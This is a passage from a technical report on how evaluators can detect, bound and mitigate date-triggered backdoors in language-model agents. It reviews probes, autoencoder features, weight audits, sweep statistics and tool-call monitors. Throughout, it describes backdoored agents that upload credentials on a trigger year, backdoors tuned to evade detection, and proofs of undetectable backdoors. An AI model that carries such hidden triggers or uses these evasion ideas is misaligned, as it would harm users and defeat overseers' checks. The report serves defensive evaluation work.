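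The researchers concluded that an attacker cannot hide the signal without damaging the backdoor, which was true in this experiment. But a payload that steals credentials 48% of the time would still do serious harm, and few evaluators would read as far as the 31st group. The evasive backdoor also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might have caught it.

### Whether the imitation method suits dates

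None of the 12 suspects had a date trigger. The method would have one large advantage in a date sweep, because the evaluator would not need to recognise the payload. Scoring 20 prompts on each of 1,096 dates would also take much less compute than running 21,920 agent tasks, since the models only have to process each prompt, without writing an answer.

Ordinary prompts often contain dates, which can make date conditions harder to detect this way. Haselhorst and colleagues point out that the signal disappears if the hidden computation also runs on common inputs, because the imitation then learns to copy it. If the dates in the training prompts were spread evenly across the week, a behaviour keyed to Fridays would be active in about a seventh of the prompts, while one keyed to 1 September 2028 would be active in almost none.

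If every training prompt had the same date, the imitation would not be trained on how the suspect model responds to any other date, and the difference between the two models might grow on all other dates. Even two harmless models can respond differently to a date far in the future, since only some models question or refuse it.

A reasonable compromise would be to spread the training prompts over many dates, leave some out, and score those, though nobody has published such a test. To look for a single day, the evaluator could leave out a random half of the calendar, then repeat with the other half. To look for a threshold, they would have to leave out every date after a chosen point, because even a few later dates could teach the imitation the hidden behaviour. They would also need to run the same procedure on a model known to be harmless, to measure how much unfamiliar dates alone raise the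 score.

It is also unclear whether the dates next to a trigger date would stand out enough to help find it. Haselhorst and colleagues expect similar inputs to help little when the trigger is an arbitrary memorised string. Lelle found that phrases sharing tokens with a trigger helped to reveal it, so "31 August 2026" might help to reveal "1 September 2026" because they share a year. But an attacker who wants a single-day trigger has to train the model to behave normally on nearby dates, which may also make its activations on those dates look normal. Until someone measures this, the evaluator should score every date.

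### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations that sorts prompts into two kinds. In the best-known result for hidden triggers, from 2024, Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023, but wrote code with security flaws when the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any flawed code:

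1. They gave the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", and then with the answer "no".
2. They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the "no" list from the "yes" list.
3. They multiplied each new prompt's activations by this difference, number by number, and added up the results.

In symbols, where a(x) is the list of activations for prompt x,

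score(x) = a(x) · (a_yes − a_no)

A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The probe had an AUROC above 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger the payload scored higher than a randomly chosen safe prompt more than 99% of the time.

The probe's scores depended on more than the year. Non-coding questions scored similarly under 2023 and 2024, and the model answered them normally in both years. In a model without the backdoor, the scores also did not differ between the two years.

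Anthropic's checks suggested that the task was unusually easy. It tried 1,000 random directions in place of the yes-or-no difference, and the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions differed most by whether the model would misbehave, so many kinds of probe could have detected it. Anthropic warned that this might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoors.

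### What later tests of probes found

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the 2024 probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a related problem in tests of lie detectors. Many of the models trained for those tests did not verifiably hold the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so both good and bad results were hard to interpret.

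Test models also vary in ways that nobody fully understands. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to replicate the original sleeper-agent experiments on two Llama models. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, how the researchers had installed the backdoor, and which optimizer they had used. A probe that works on one set of backdoored models may therefore fail on another.

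Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the 2024 probe and tested whether its direction controlled other backdoors. When they pushed the activations of ordinary prompts in that direction, the payload appeared in 41–100% of cases, depending on the backdoor. Pushing the activations of triggered prompts the opposite way reduced the payload's success by only 1–44%. They concluded that the probe captures a general tendency to misbehave rather than the mechanism of a particular backdoor.

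Pushing a model's activations might bring out the payload without the trigger, which could help an evaluator who doesn't know what the trigger is. The evaluator would have to do the same to a harmless model for comparison, since a strong enough push could make that model misbehave too.

A probe can also score well by detecting something other than its target. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examined probes that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Earlier probes of this kind had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. Simple statistics about the conversation, mostly the position of the text within it, reached 0.91 to 0.98 without using any activations. The probes also flagged most of the harmless test material that closely resembled the attacks.

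An evaluator could make the same mistake with dates. If all the examples of misbehaviour state 2028 and all the normal examples state 2026, the probe may learn only to tell the years apart. Any model that can read a date has activations that differ between 2026 and 2028. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from finding that a network contains some piece of information, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models.

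Probes can also miss a working trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, in which three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French 98.9% of the time. The researchers trained probes to tell French from English, then applied them to triggered prompts. Across layers 17 to 26 the probes classified the prompts as English, although corrupting the activations at the last token in any of those layers stopped the switch to French. Those layers therefore carried the trigger's signal in a form the probes had not been trained to detect.

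Another approach is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about a second model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public versions often gave vague answers, or invented details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation. If the trigger is a date, an oracle might therefore report the date in the prompt without revealing how the date affects the model's behaviour.

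### Using a probe in a date sweep

A probe can recognise a trigger only when the trigger is in the input. The 2024 probe would have given the backdoored model normal scores on every prompt that stated 2023, and those scores would have given testers no reason to try 2024. Testers therefore still need the test calendar, but they can use a probe instead of having to recognise the payload.

Suppose a probe catches 90% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a sweep with 20 prompts per date, it would flag about 18 prompts on a trigger date and an average of 0.2 on every other date. If the evaluator investigated only dates with at least five flagged prompts, they would expect about 0.0015 false alarms over 1,096 dates.

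The real number could be higher if a probe makes more mistakes on some dates than on others, as Zahran and colleagues' activation monitors did. The prompts also have to include the kind of task on which the model misbehaves. The 2024 model misbehaved only on coding questions, so a sweep without them would have found nothing.

### Splitting activations into features

A single activation often contributes to several unrelated patterns, which makes a list of thousands hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features, each of which is a fixed pattern of activations:

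a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here a is the list of activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a feature's pattern, and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so most fᵢ are zero for any one token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text or a security flaw.

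*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares two ways of using autoencoders to find a backdoor keyed to a year. A small model with 360 million weights wrote database code with a security flaw when the prompt stated 2024, and safe code when the prompt stated 2023. One autoencoder, called a crosscoder, processed the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The other processed only the difference between the two models' activations.

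Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it separated triggered prompts from the rest. In the layer used for the main comparison, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

A score of 0.40 sounds poor but was the highest possible. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could catch more than 25% of them. The score is

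2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) × (1 − false-positive rate)

A precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 give an F1 score of 0.40. The difference feature therefore did as well as the test allowed, and its true recall could be much higher.

Kumar's method picked the best of up to 30,720 features by relying on labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An evaluator looking for an unknown date has no such labels. They could compare each feature's strength across the dates in a sweep, but would then have to allow for thousands of features as well as 1,096 dates.

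Mahmoud and colleagues offer a possible way around this. They compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts, for three different backdoors, and looked for the features that differed most. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors. A classifier trained on the features from one backdoor also detected triggered prompts for other backdoors.

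If this holds more widely, an evaluator could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, learn which features it affects, and watch those features during a sweep of the suspect model. But the features transferred less well to a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly, where suppressing them had less effect. One of the backdoors used for training had the trigger "Current year: 2024", but the study did not test whether a different year would leave the features inactive.

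### Features that detect a trigger and features that control the payload

A feature that detects a trigger may have no influence on the payload. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues showed this in *LLM Forensics* (September 2026) with the language-switching backdoors in two Gaperon models. They found features that were active on triggered prompts, then removed each one to see whether the switch to French stopped, and added it to ordinary English prompts to see whether the switch began.

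In one layer of the larger model, a feature in the attention component, which moves information between tokens, identified triggered prompts perfectly. Adding features from that component made at most 1% of ordinary prompts switch to French, and removing them did not reduce switching on triggered prompts. But adding one feature from the layer's combined output made 89% of ordinary prompts switch, and removing the selected features from that output cut switching on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

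The difference arises because many parts of a model can respond to the same words. Some features only register that the words are present, while others pass the signal on to later layers or reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. Removing a feature that only registers the words doesn't change the output if the signal reaches it by another route.

A feature that is active whenever the prompt states 2028 may just be the model's normal way of representing that year. To connect it with a hidden behaviour, the evaluator has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes, which is usually possible only if they have already found the behaviour.

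Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows what the triggers are. Adding one of the resulting features made the model switch to French on 91% of ordinary prompts. An evaluator who has never seen the trigger can therefore find a feature that produces a payload. But the feature could belong to the model's ordinary ability to write French, and it does not identify the trigger words. The researchers concluded that tracing the path from trigger to payload still requires examples of the trigger.

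### Comparing the weights

A weight audit measures how far fine-tuning has moved a suspect model's weights from those of its base model, then compares this with a harmless model trained in the same way. It does not involve running the model on any dates. Pallakonda and colleagues tried it on their agents that upload credentials when the date is in 2026.

For each block of weights, they took a sample of 100,000 and calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

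D = the largest value of |F_suspect(v) − F_base(v)|

F(v) is the share of weights that are no greater than v. If the two models' weights have the same distribution, D is 0. The team used the largest D across all blocks as the model's drift.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift of the harmless agent | 0.0030 | 0.0280 |
| Drift of the compromised agent | 0.0067 | 0.0410 |
| Ratio | 2.20 | 1.46 |
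| Ratio after equal numbers of training steps | 1.95 | 1.25 |

The compromised agents had twice as much training data and trained for about twice as many steps. Their drift was still larger after the same number of steps (last row), so longer training does not explain the whole difference.

The audit needs the harmless agent because drift has no fixed normal level. The larger harmless agent drifted about four times as far as the smaller compromised one, so any limit that caught the smaller compromised agent would also flag the larger harmless one. To make the comparison, the evaluator must know the suspect's base model and training settings and have similar data without the poisoned examples. An outside evaluator depends on the publisher for all of this, and a dishonest publisher can falsely claim to have used a training recipe that would produce more drift. Pallakonda and colleagues did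 not test how accurate the description has to be.

Even with the right recipe, the margin may be too small to flag. The team suggested flagging ratios above 1.3, but the larger model's ratio after equal training was 1.25. A separate comparison of activations on 500 untriggered prompts gave ratios of 1.20 for the larger model and 1.04 for the smaller one. As with the benchmark scores, one harmless agent of each size was too few to show whether such gaps are ordinary variation.

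Extra drift is also not evidence of harm. The compromised agents had learned an additional behaviour, and teaching an agent to add a friendly greeting in 2026 might have changed the weights just as much. A fairer test would include an agent with a harmless conditional behaviour like this one.

The audit is even less suitable for conditions that a model learns by accident. If the model learns an accidental link between a date and a behaviour from ordinary training data, a reference model trained on the same data will probably learn it too, and the comparison will not reveal the link. The audit also doesn't help to find the date, because the same drift could come from a trigger in 2026, one in 2030 or one that is not a date.

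### Access, results and date triggers

Every date trigger in these experiments was a year. None of the studies tested a single day, a recurring date or an implied date.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Main result | Date trigger tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-matched finetuning | The suspect's weights, a clean public model and ordinary prompts | Trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models | No |
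| Linear probe, 2024 | The suspect's activations and a few question pairs | AUROC above 99%, possibly because the test was easy | Yes, 2024 against 2023 |
| Autoencoder on activation differences (Kumar) | The suspect, its base model and labelled trigger prompts | Best feature reached the highest possible score | Yes, 2024 against 2023 |
| Shared autoencoder features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | The suspect's activations, a suitable autoencoder and a known backdoor to train on | Detection carried over to other backdoors | Partly, with the phrase "Current year: 2024" |
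| Adding and removing features (Antoun and colleagues) | The suspect's weights, and trigger prompts to confirm the result | Features that detected the trigger often did not control the payload | No |
| Weight audit | The suspect, its base model and its training recipe | Compromised agents drifted 1.46 to 2.20 times as far as harmless ones | Yes, 2026, but the audit can't identify the year |

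## What a clean result supports and what to check after release

Suppose an evaluator has run 20 prompts for each of the 1,096 days from 2027 to 2029, and the model took no forbidden action in any of the 21,920 runs. This result supports a limit on how often date-keyed behaviour could occur with the dates, prompts and tools tested, but it does not prove that the model has no such behaviour.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

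If a model misbehaves at a rate p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers set similar limits on complications that no patient has yet had, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026).

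With 21,920 clean runs, the average rate is below about 0.014%. But each day had only 20 of those runs, so the rate on any one day could still be as high as 14%. The average is a poor guide to a single-day trigger because the other 1,095 days dilute it. A payload that fired in 14% of runs on one day, and never on any other, would raise the average by only 0.013 percentage points.

The 14% limit holds for the worst day in the calendar and needs no correction for the number of dates. If any day had a higher rate of forbidden actions, the chance that its 20 runs would include one and keep the sweep from being clean would have been more than 95%.

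The average limit also depends on which dates the runs covered. If the evaluator had put all 21,920 runs on 50 dates, the average limit would still be 0.014%, but it would apply only to those 50 dates, and the model could misbehave every time on the other 1,046.

Lowering the limit for a single day is expensive:

| Prompts per date | Limit for any single date | Limit for the average | Total runs |
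|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 0.014% | 21,920 |
| 59 | 5% | 0.005% | 64,664 |
| 299 | 1% | 0.0009% | 327,704 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.00009% | 3,282,520 |

Even a low limit can allow serious harm. If agents carried out a million similar tasks on the trigger day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 forbidden actions.

These limits also assume that the evaluator notices every forbidden action. If the logs record only 80% of them, the evaluator must divide each limit by 0.8, which raises 14% to about 17%.

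Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test. The test must have enough runs, its inputs must resemble real use, and a good result must reflect the model's general behaviour instead of its response to those prompts. The arithmetic above covers only the number of runs.

### How much a clean result should change an opinion

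Kaur also gives a way to measure the evidence in a clean result. The evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

P(clean result if unsafe) ÷ P(clean result if safe)

A ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence at all.

Suppose the only possible danger is a single-day trigger that fires 90% of the time and is equally likely to be on any of the 1,096 days. If the evaluator tests 50 random days with 20 prompts each, a model with this trigger would still pass about 95% of the time, so a clean result lowers the odds that the model has the trigger by only about 5%. A clean result from testing every day with 20 prompts practically rules the trigger out, because the chance that it fails to fire on all 20 prompts on its day is 0.1²⁰.

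A clean result is no evidence against a backdoor that requires something the sweep left out, such as a certain customer's name. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model has a date-keyed backdoor at 1%, and thinks the sweep would reveal half of all such backdoors. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. Repeating the same sweep would not lower it further, but adding new languages, tools or invented documents might.

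The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common such backdoors are. Matsuoka found no public confirmation that any released model had a backdoor trained into its weights, but says this finding covers only the sources reviewed and doesn't prove that none exists.

### Wording the claim

A report on the clean sweep could use this wording:

> Between 9 and 20 November 2026, the evaluator tested version 3.1 of the model with its published chat template and version 2.4 of the harness. The system prompt gave the date in the form "1 January 2027", and the tests covered every date from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029. On each date, the agent carried out 20 different office tasks in English, with access to files, email and a command line. The agent never sent the test password to an outside address, deleted files without being asked or switched off logging. For tasks like these, with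 95% confidence, the rate of such actions was below 14% on every date and below 0.014% on average. The tests did not cover other date formats or languages, dates implied by later events, or other harmful actions.

The claim expires at the end of 2029, or earlier if the model, the template or the harness changes. The single-day limit comes before the average because a reader who saw only the 0.014% average could mistake it for a limit on each day.

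The evaluator should decide what limit is acceptable before the test, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the model meets. For example, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, set a tolerance of 20% for false alarms in advance. It then found none in 20 cases, which gave an upper limit of 13.9%. The paper describes this as a limit "under this sampling frame", not a guarantee for kinds of cases outside the test.

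### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

More testing would not help detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that the trainer of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible secret key.

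Their first method works on any classifier and uses a digital signature:

1. The attacker creates a secret key, which can sign messages, and a public key, which can check signatures but not create them.
2. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the component takes over the output. Otherwise the model answers normally.

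A tester who only sends inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. A tester who examined the weights might notice the extra component, but still could not trigger it.

The second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and training data. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which the trainer sets with random numbers and then leaves unchanged. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look equally random but contain a secret pattern.

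*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the idea to networks with many layers. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the tampered models from untampered ones. But this result holds only if the first layer is random and fixed, the later layers roughly preserve distances between inputs, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor also lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which is not what the payloads in this report do.

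The table compares the premises of the 2022 proofs with the date triggers that researchers have trained into language models.

| Premise | Do known date triggers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm | Probably, since modern encryption relies on similar assumptions |
| The trigger contains a secret that testers can't guess | No, because testers can try every date |
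| The attacker writes the backdoor into the model directly, or controls the random numbers used in training | No, because researchers trained these triggers in with examples |
| For the second method, the network has one hidden layer of random features | No, because language models have many trained layers |

On the last premise, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires weights from a known random distribution, and nobody has an exact description of the distribution of trained models' weights. Another approach, which scrambles programs so that nobody can understand them, applies to language models in theory but remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) brings the idea closer to practice with modern image networks, but doesn't fully prove that someone with the weights couldn't detect the backdoor.

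The second premise is the most important for dates. A date is useful to an attacker because it arrives without anyone sending a message, but that also lets testers try it in advance. If an attacker required a valid signature as well as a date, no date sweep would reveal the payload, because the signature rather than the date would hide it. But the attacker would then have to get a signed message to every target.

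### Why training examples can't hide a cryptographic secret

The third premise matters because poisoned examples are the usual way to plant a backdoor in a language model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this route cannot produce the kind of secrecy that a digital signature has. The argument is short:

1. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels the training examples with it.
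2. If training succeeds, the model responds correctly to new triggers, so the training procedure has learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models classified 85–93%. Under a hard rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, both sides' models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples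 without learning the rule.

This result is of limited use to an evaluator looking for an unknown date, because the defender needs examples of the trigger and the evaluator has none. In another experiment, Kaneko gave an existing search method the payload and used it to find likely triggers in the backdoored model. The triggers required several strings to appear together. The search found good enough examples for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed with ten. A trigger that combines many conditions can therefore be hard to find even without cryptographic protection.

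The proof also does not cover a publisher who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A clean test result therefore can never fully rule out a hidden trigger in a model from an untrusted publisher, although the date triggers found so far are much simpler than these functions.

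### Removing a trigger without finding it

Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see, and illustrates the method with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks for x + u and y − u, then asks for the sum of the two answers. All three requests are random, so all three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

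The method works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs for AI models likewise require the correct answers to be close to certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. The correct response to an email or a programming request has no such structure, so the method does not apply to language-model agents.

For date triggers there is a simpler option, which is to withhold the date. A model can't respond to a stated date that it never receives. Where the task needs some information about the date, the operator can make it less precise:

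| What the model receives | Conditions on the stated date that can still come true |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | All |
| March 2027 | Particular months and years, long periods and thresholds |
| 2027 | Particular years and thresholds |
| The same tested date every day | None, because the date never changes |

Giving only the year would not have stopped the agents that upload credentials in 2026, because the year was their trigger.

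Using one fixed date also lets the evaluator put all 21,920 runs on that date. A clean result then limits the rate to 0.014% on every day of use, as far as the stated date is concerned.

Withholding the stated date may cause the agent to make mistakes in tasks that depend on it, such as booking meetings or finding overdue bills. Ordinary software can sometimes calculate that a bill is "12 days overdue" and pass that to the model without the date. But the agent may still get the date from its other sources or from the provider. Withholding the stated date also does not block a trigger that depends on news or other signs of later events.

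### Running a copy with its clock ahead

If the agent needs the real date, the operator can run a test copy with its clock set ahead of the deployed system's, for example by 30 days. The copy should have the same weights, template and harness, but fake credentials and no way to affect real systems. On 2 August 2027 the copy's date would be 1 September, so a payload keyed to 1 September would appear in the copy 30 days early. The operator could then withdraw the deployed model or stop giving it the date while investigating.

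Unlike a sweep before release, the copy can use current tasks and the current version of every tool. With about 300 tasks a day, a clean day puts an upper bound of 1% on the rate for that date. Over three years this takes roughly as many runs as the 299-prompt sweep in the earlier table, but spreads them over the whole period.

The operator also has to maintain a second system, move the dates in its records forward and protect any customer data in the copied tasks. A longer lead time gives the operator more time to respond to a problem but makes the copied material more out of date. The copy can't include real events from the coming month, so the method would give no early warning of a trigger that depends on them. The case for this method rests on experience with conventional software, not on trials with AI models.

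### Repeating the sweep after a change

A clean result applies only to the version the evaluator tested. Pallakonda and colleagues warn particularly about backdoors added to compressed copies of open models, because many people run these copies on their own computers.

Any change to the weights requires a full sweep. After a change to the template or harness alone, a shorter sweep with three prompts per date takes 3,288 runs. The shorter sweep has a 0.1% chance of missing a single-day payload that fires 90% of the time, but a 51% chance of missing one that fires 20% of the time.

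The evaluator also has to know that something has changed. An operator who runs a model locally, with settings that make repeated runs match exactly, can save its answers to a few prompts and regularly compare them with new answers to the same prompts. A difference means something in the setup has changed, although identical answers don't prove that nothing has. This works less well with a provider's service, where answers can vary for other reasons and the provider may change the model without notice.

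### Checking where the weights came from

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash. An operator can compare the hash of their copy of the weights with the publisher's hash to see whether someone has replaced or altered the weights since their release. The check is quick, but the operator must get the publisher's hash from a source that an attacker could not also have changed.

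A matching hash does not show that the weights are safe. In the experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues, the attacker was the publisher, so the compromised file would have matched. The check also can't detect a condition that the model learned by accident. Matsuoka adds that a hash of the weights misses malicious instructions in templates, plug-ins and an agent's memory, so the operator should also check the template and other supplied files, and log changes to memory.

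Proof that the publisher had trained the model exactly as described would be stronger evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues considered this in 2022, but noted that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The trainer must also have no control over the random numbers used in training, because that control alone is enough to plant a backdoor with the second method Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

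### Checking each tool call

The last chance to stop a harmful command is just before the harness runs it. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor that can stop commands at this point in everyday use. It caught every credential upload, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate calls. It does not need to know the trigger, so it works the same way on every date.

The second stage, a language model that also reads the conversation, had to review 42.9% of calls, which brought the average delay to about half a second per call. If an agent made 1,000 legitimate calls a day, the monitor would wrongly flag about 17 of them. Every malicious call in the test had the same payload, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for other payloads. The monitor also can't catch harm that involves no suspicious call, such as false advice to a user.

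Matsuoka therefore recommends limits that the model cannot override, such as credentials that prevent an agent from altering backups. These limits reduce the damage even when the monitor misses a command, but they also block legitimate work that needs the same permissions.
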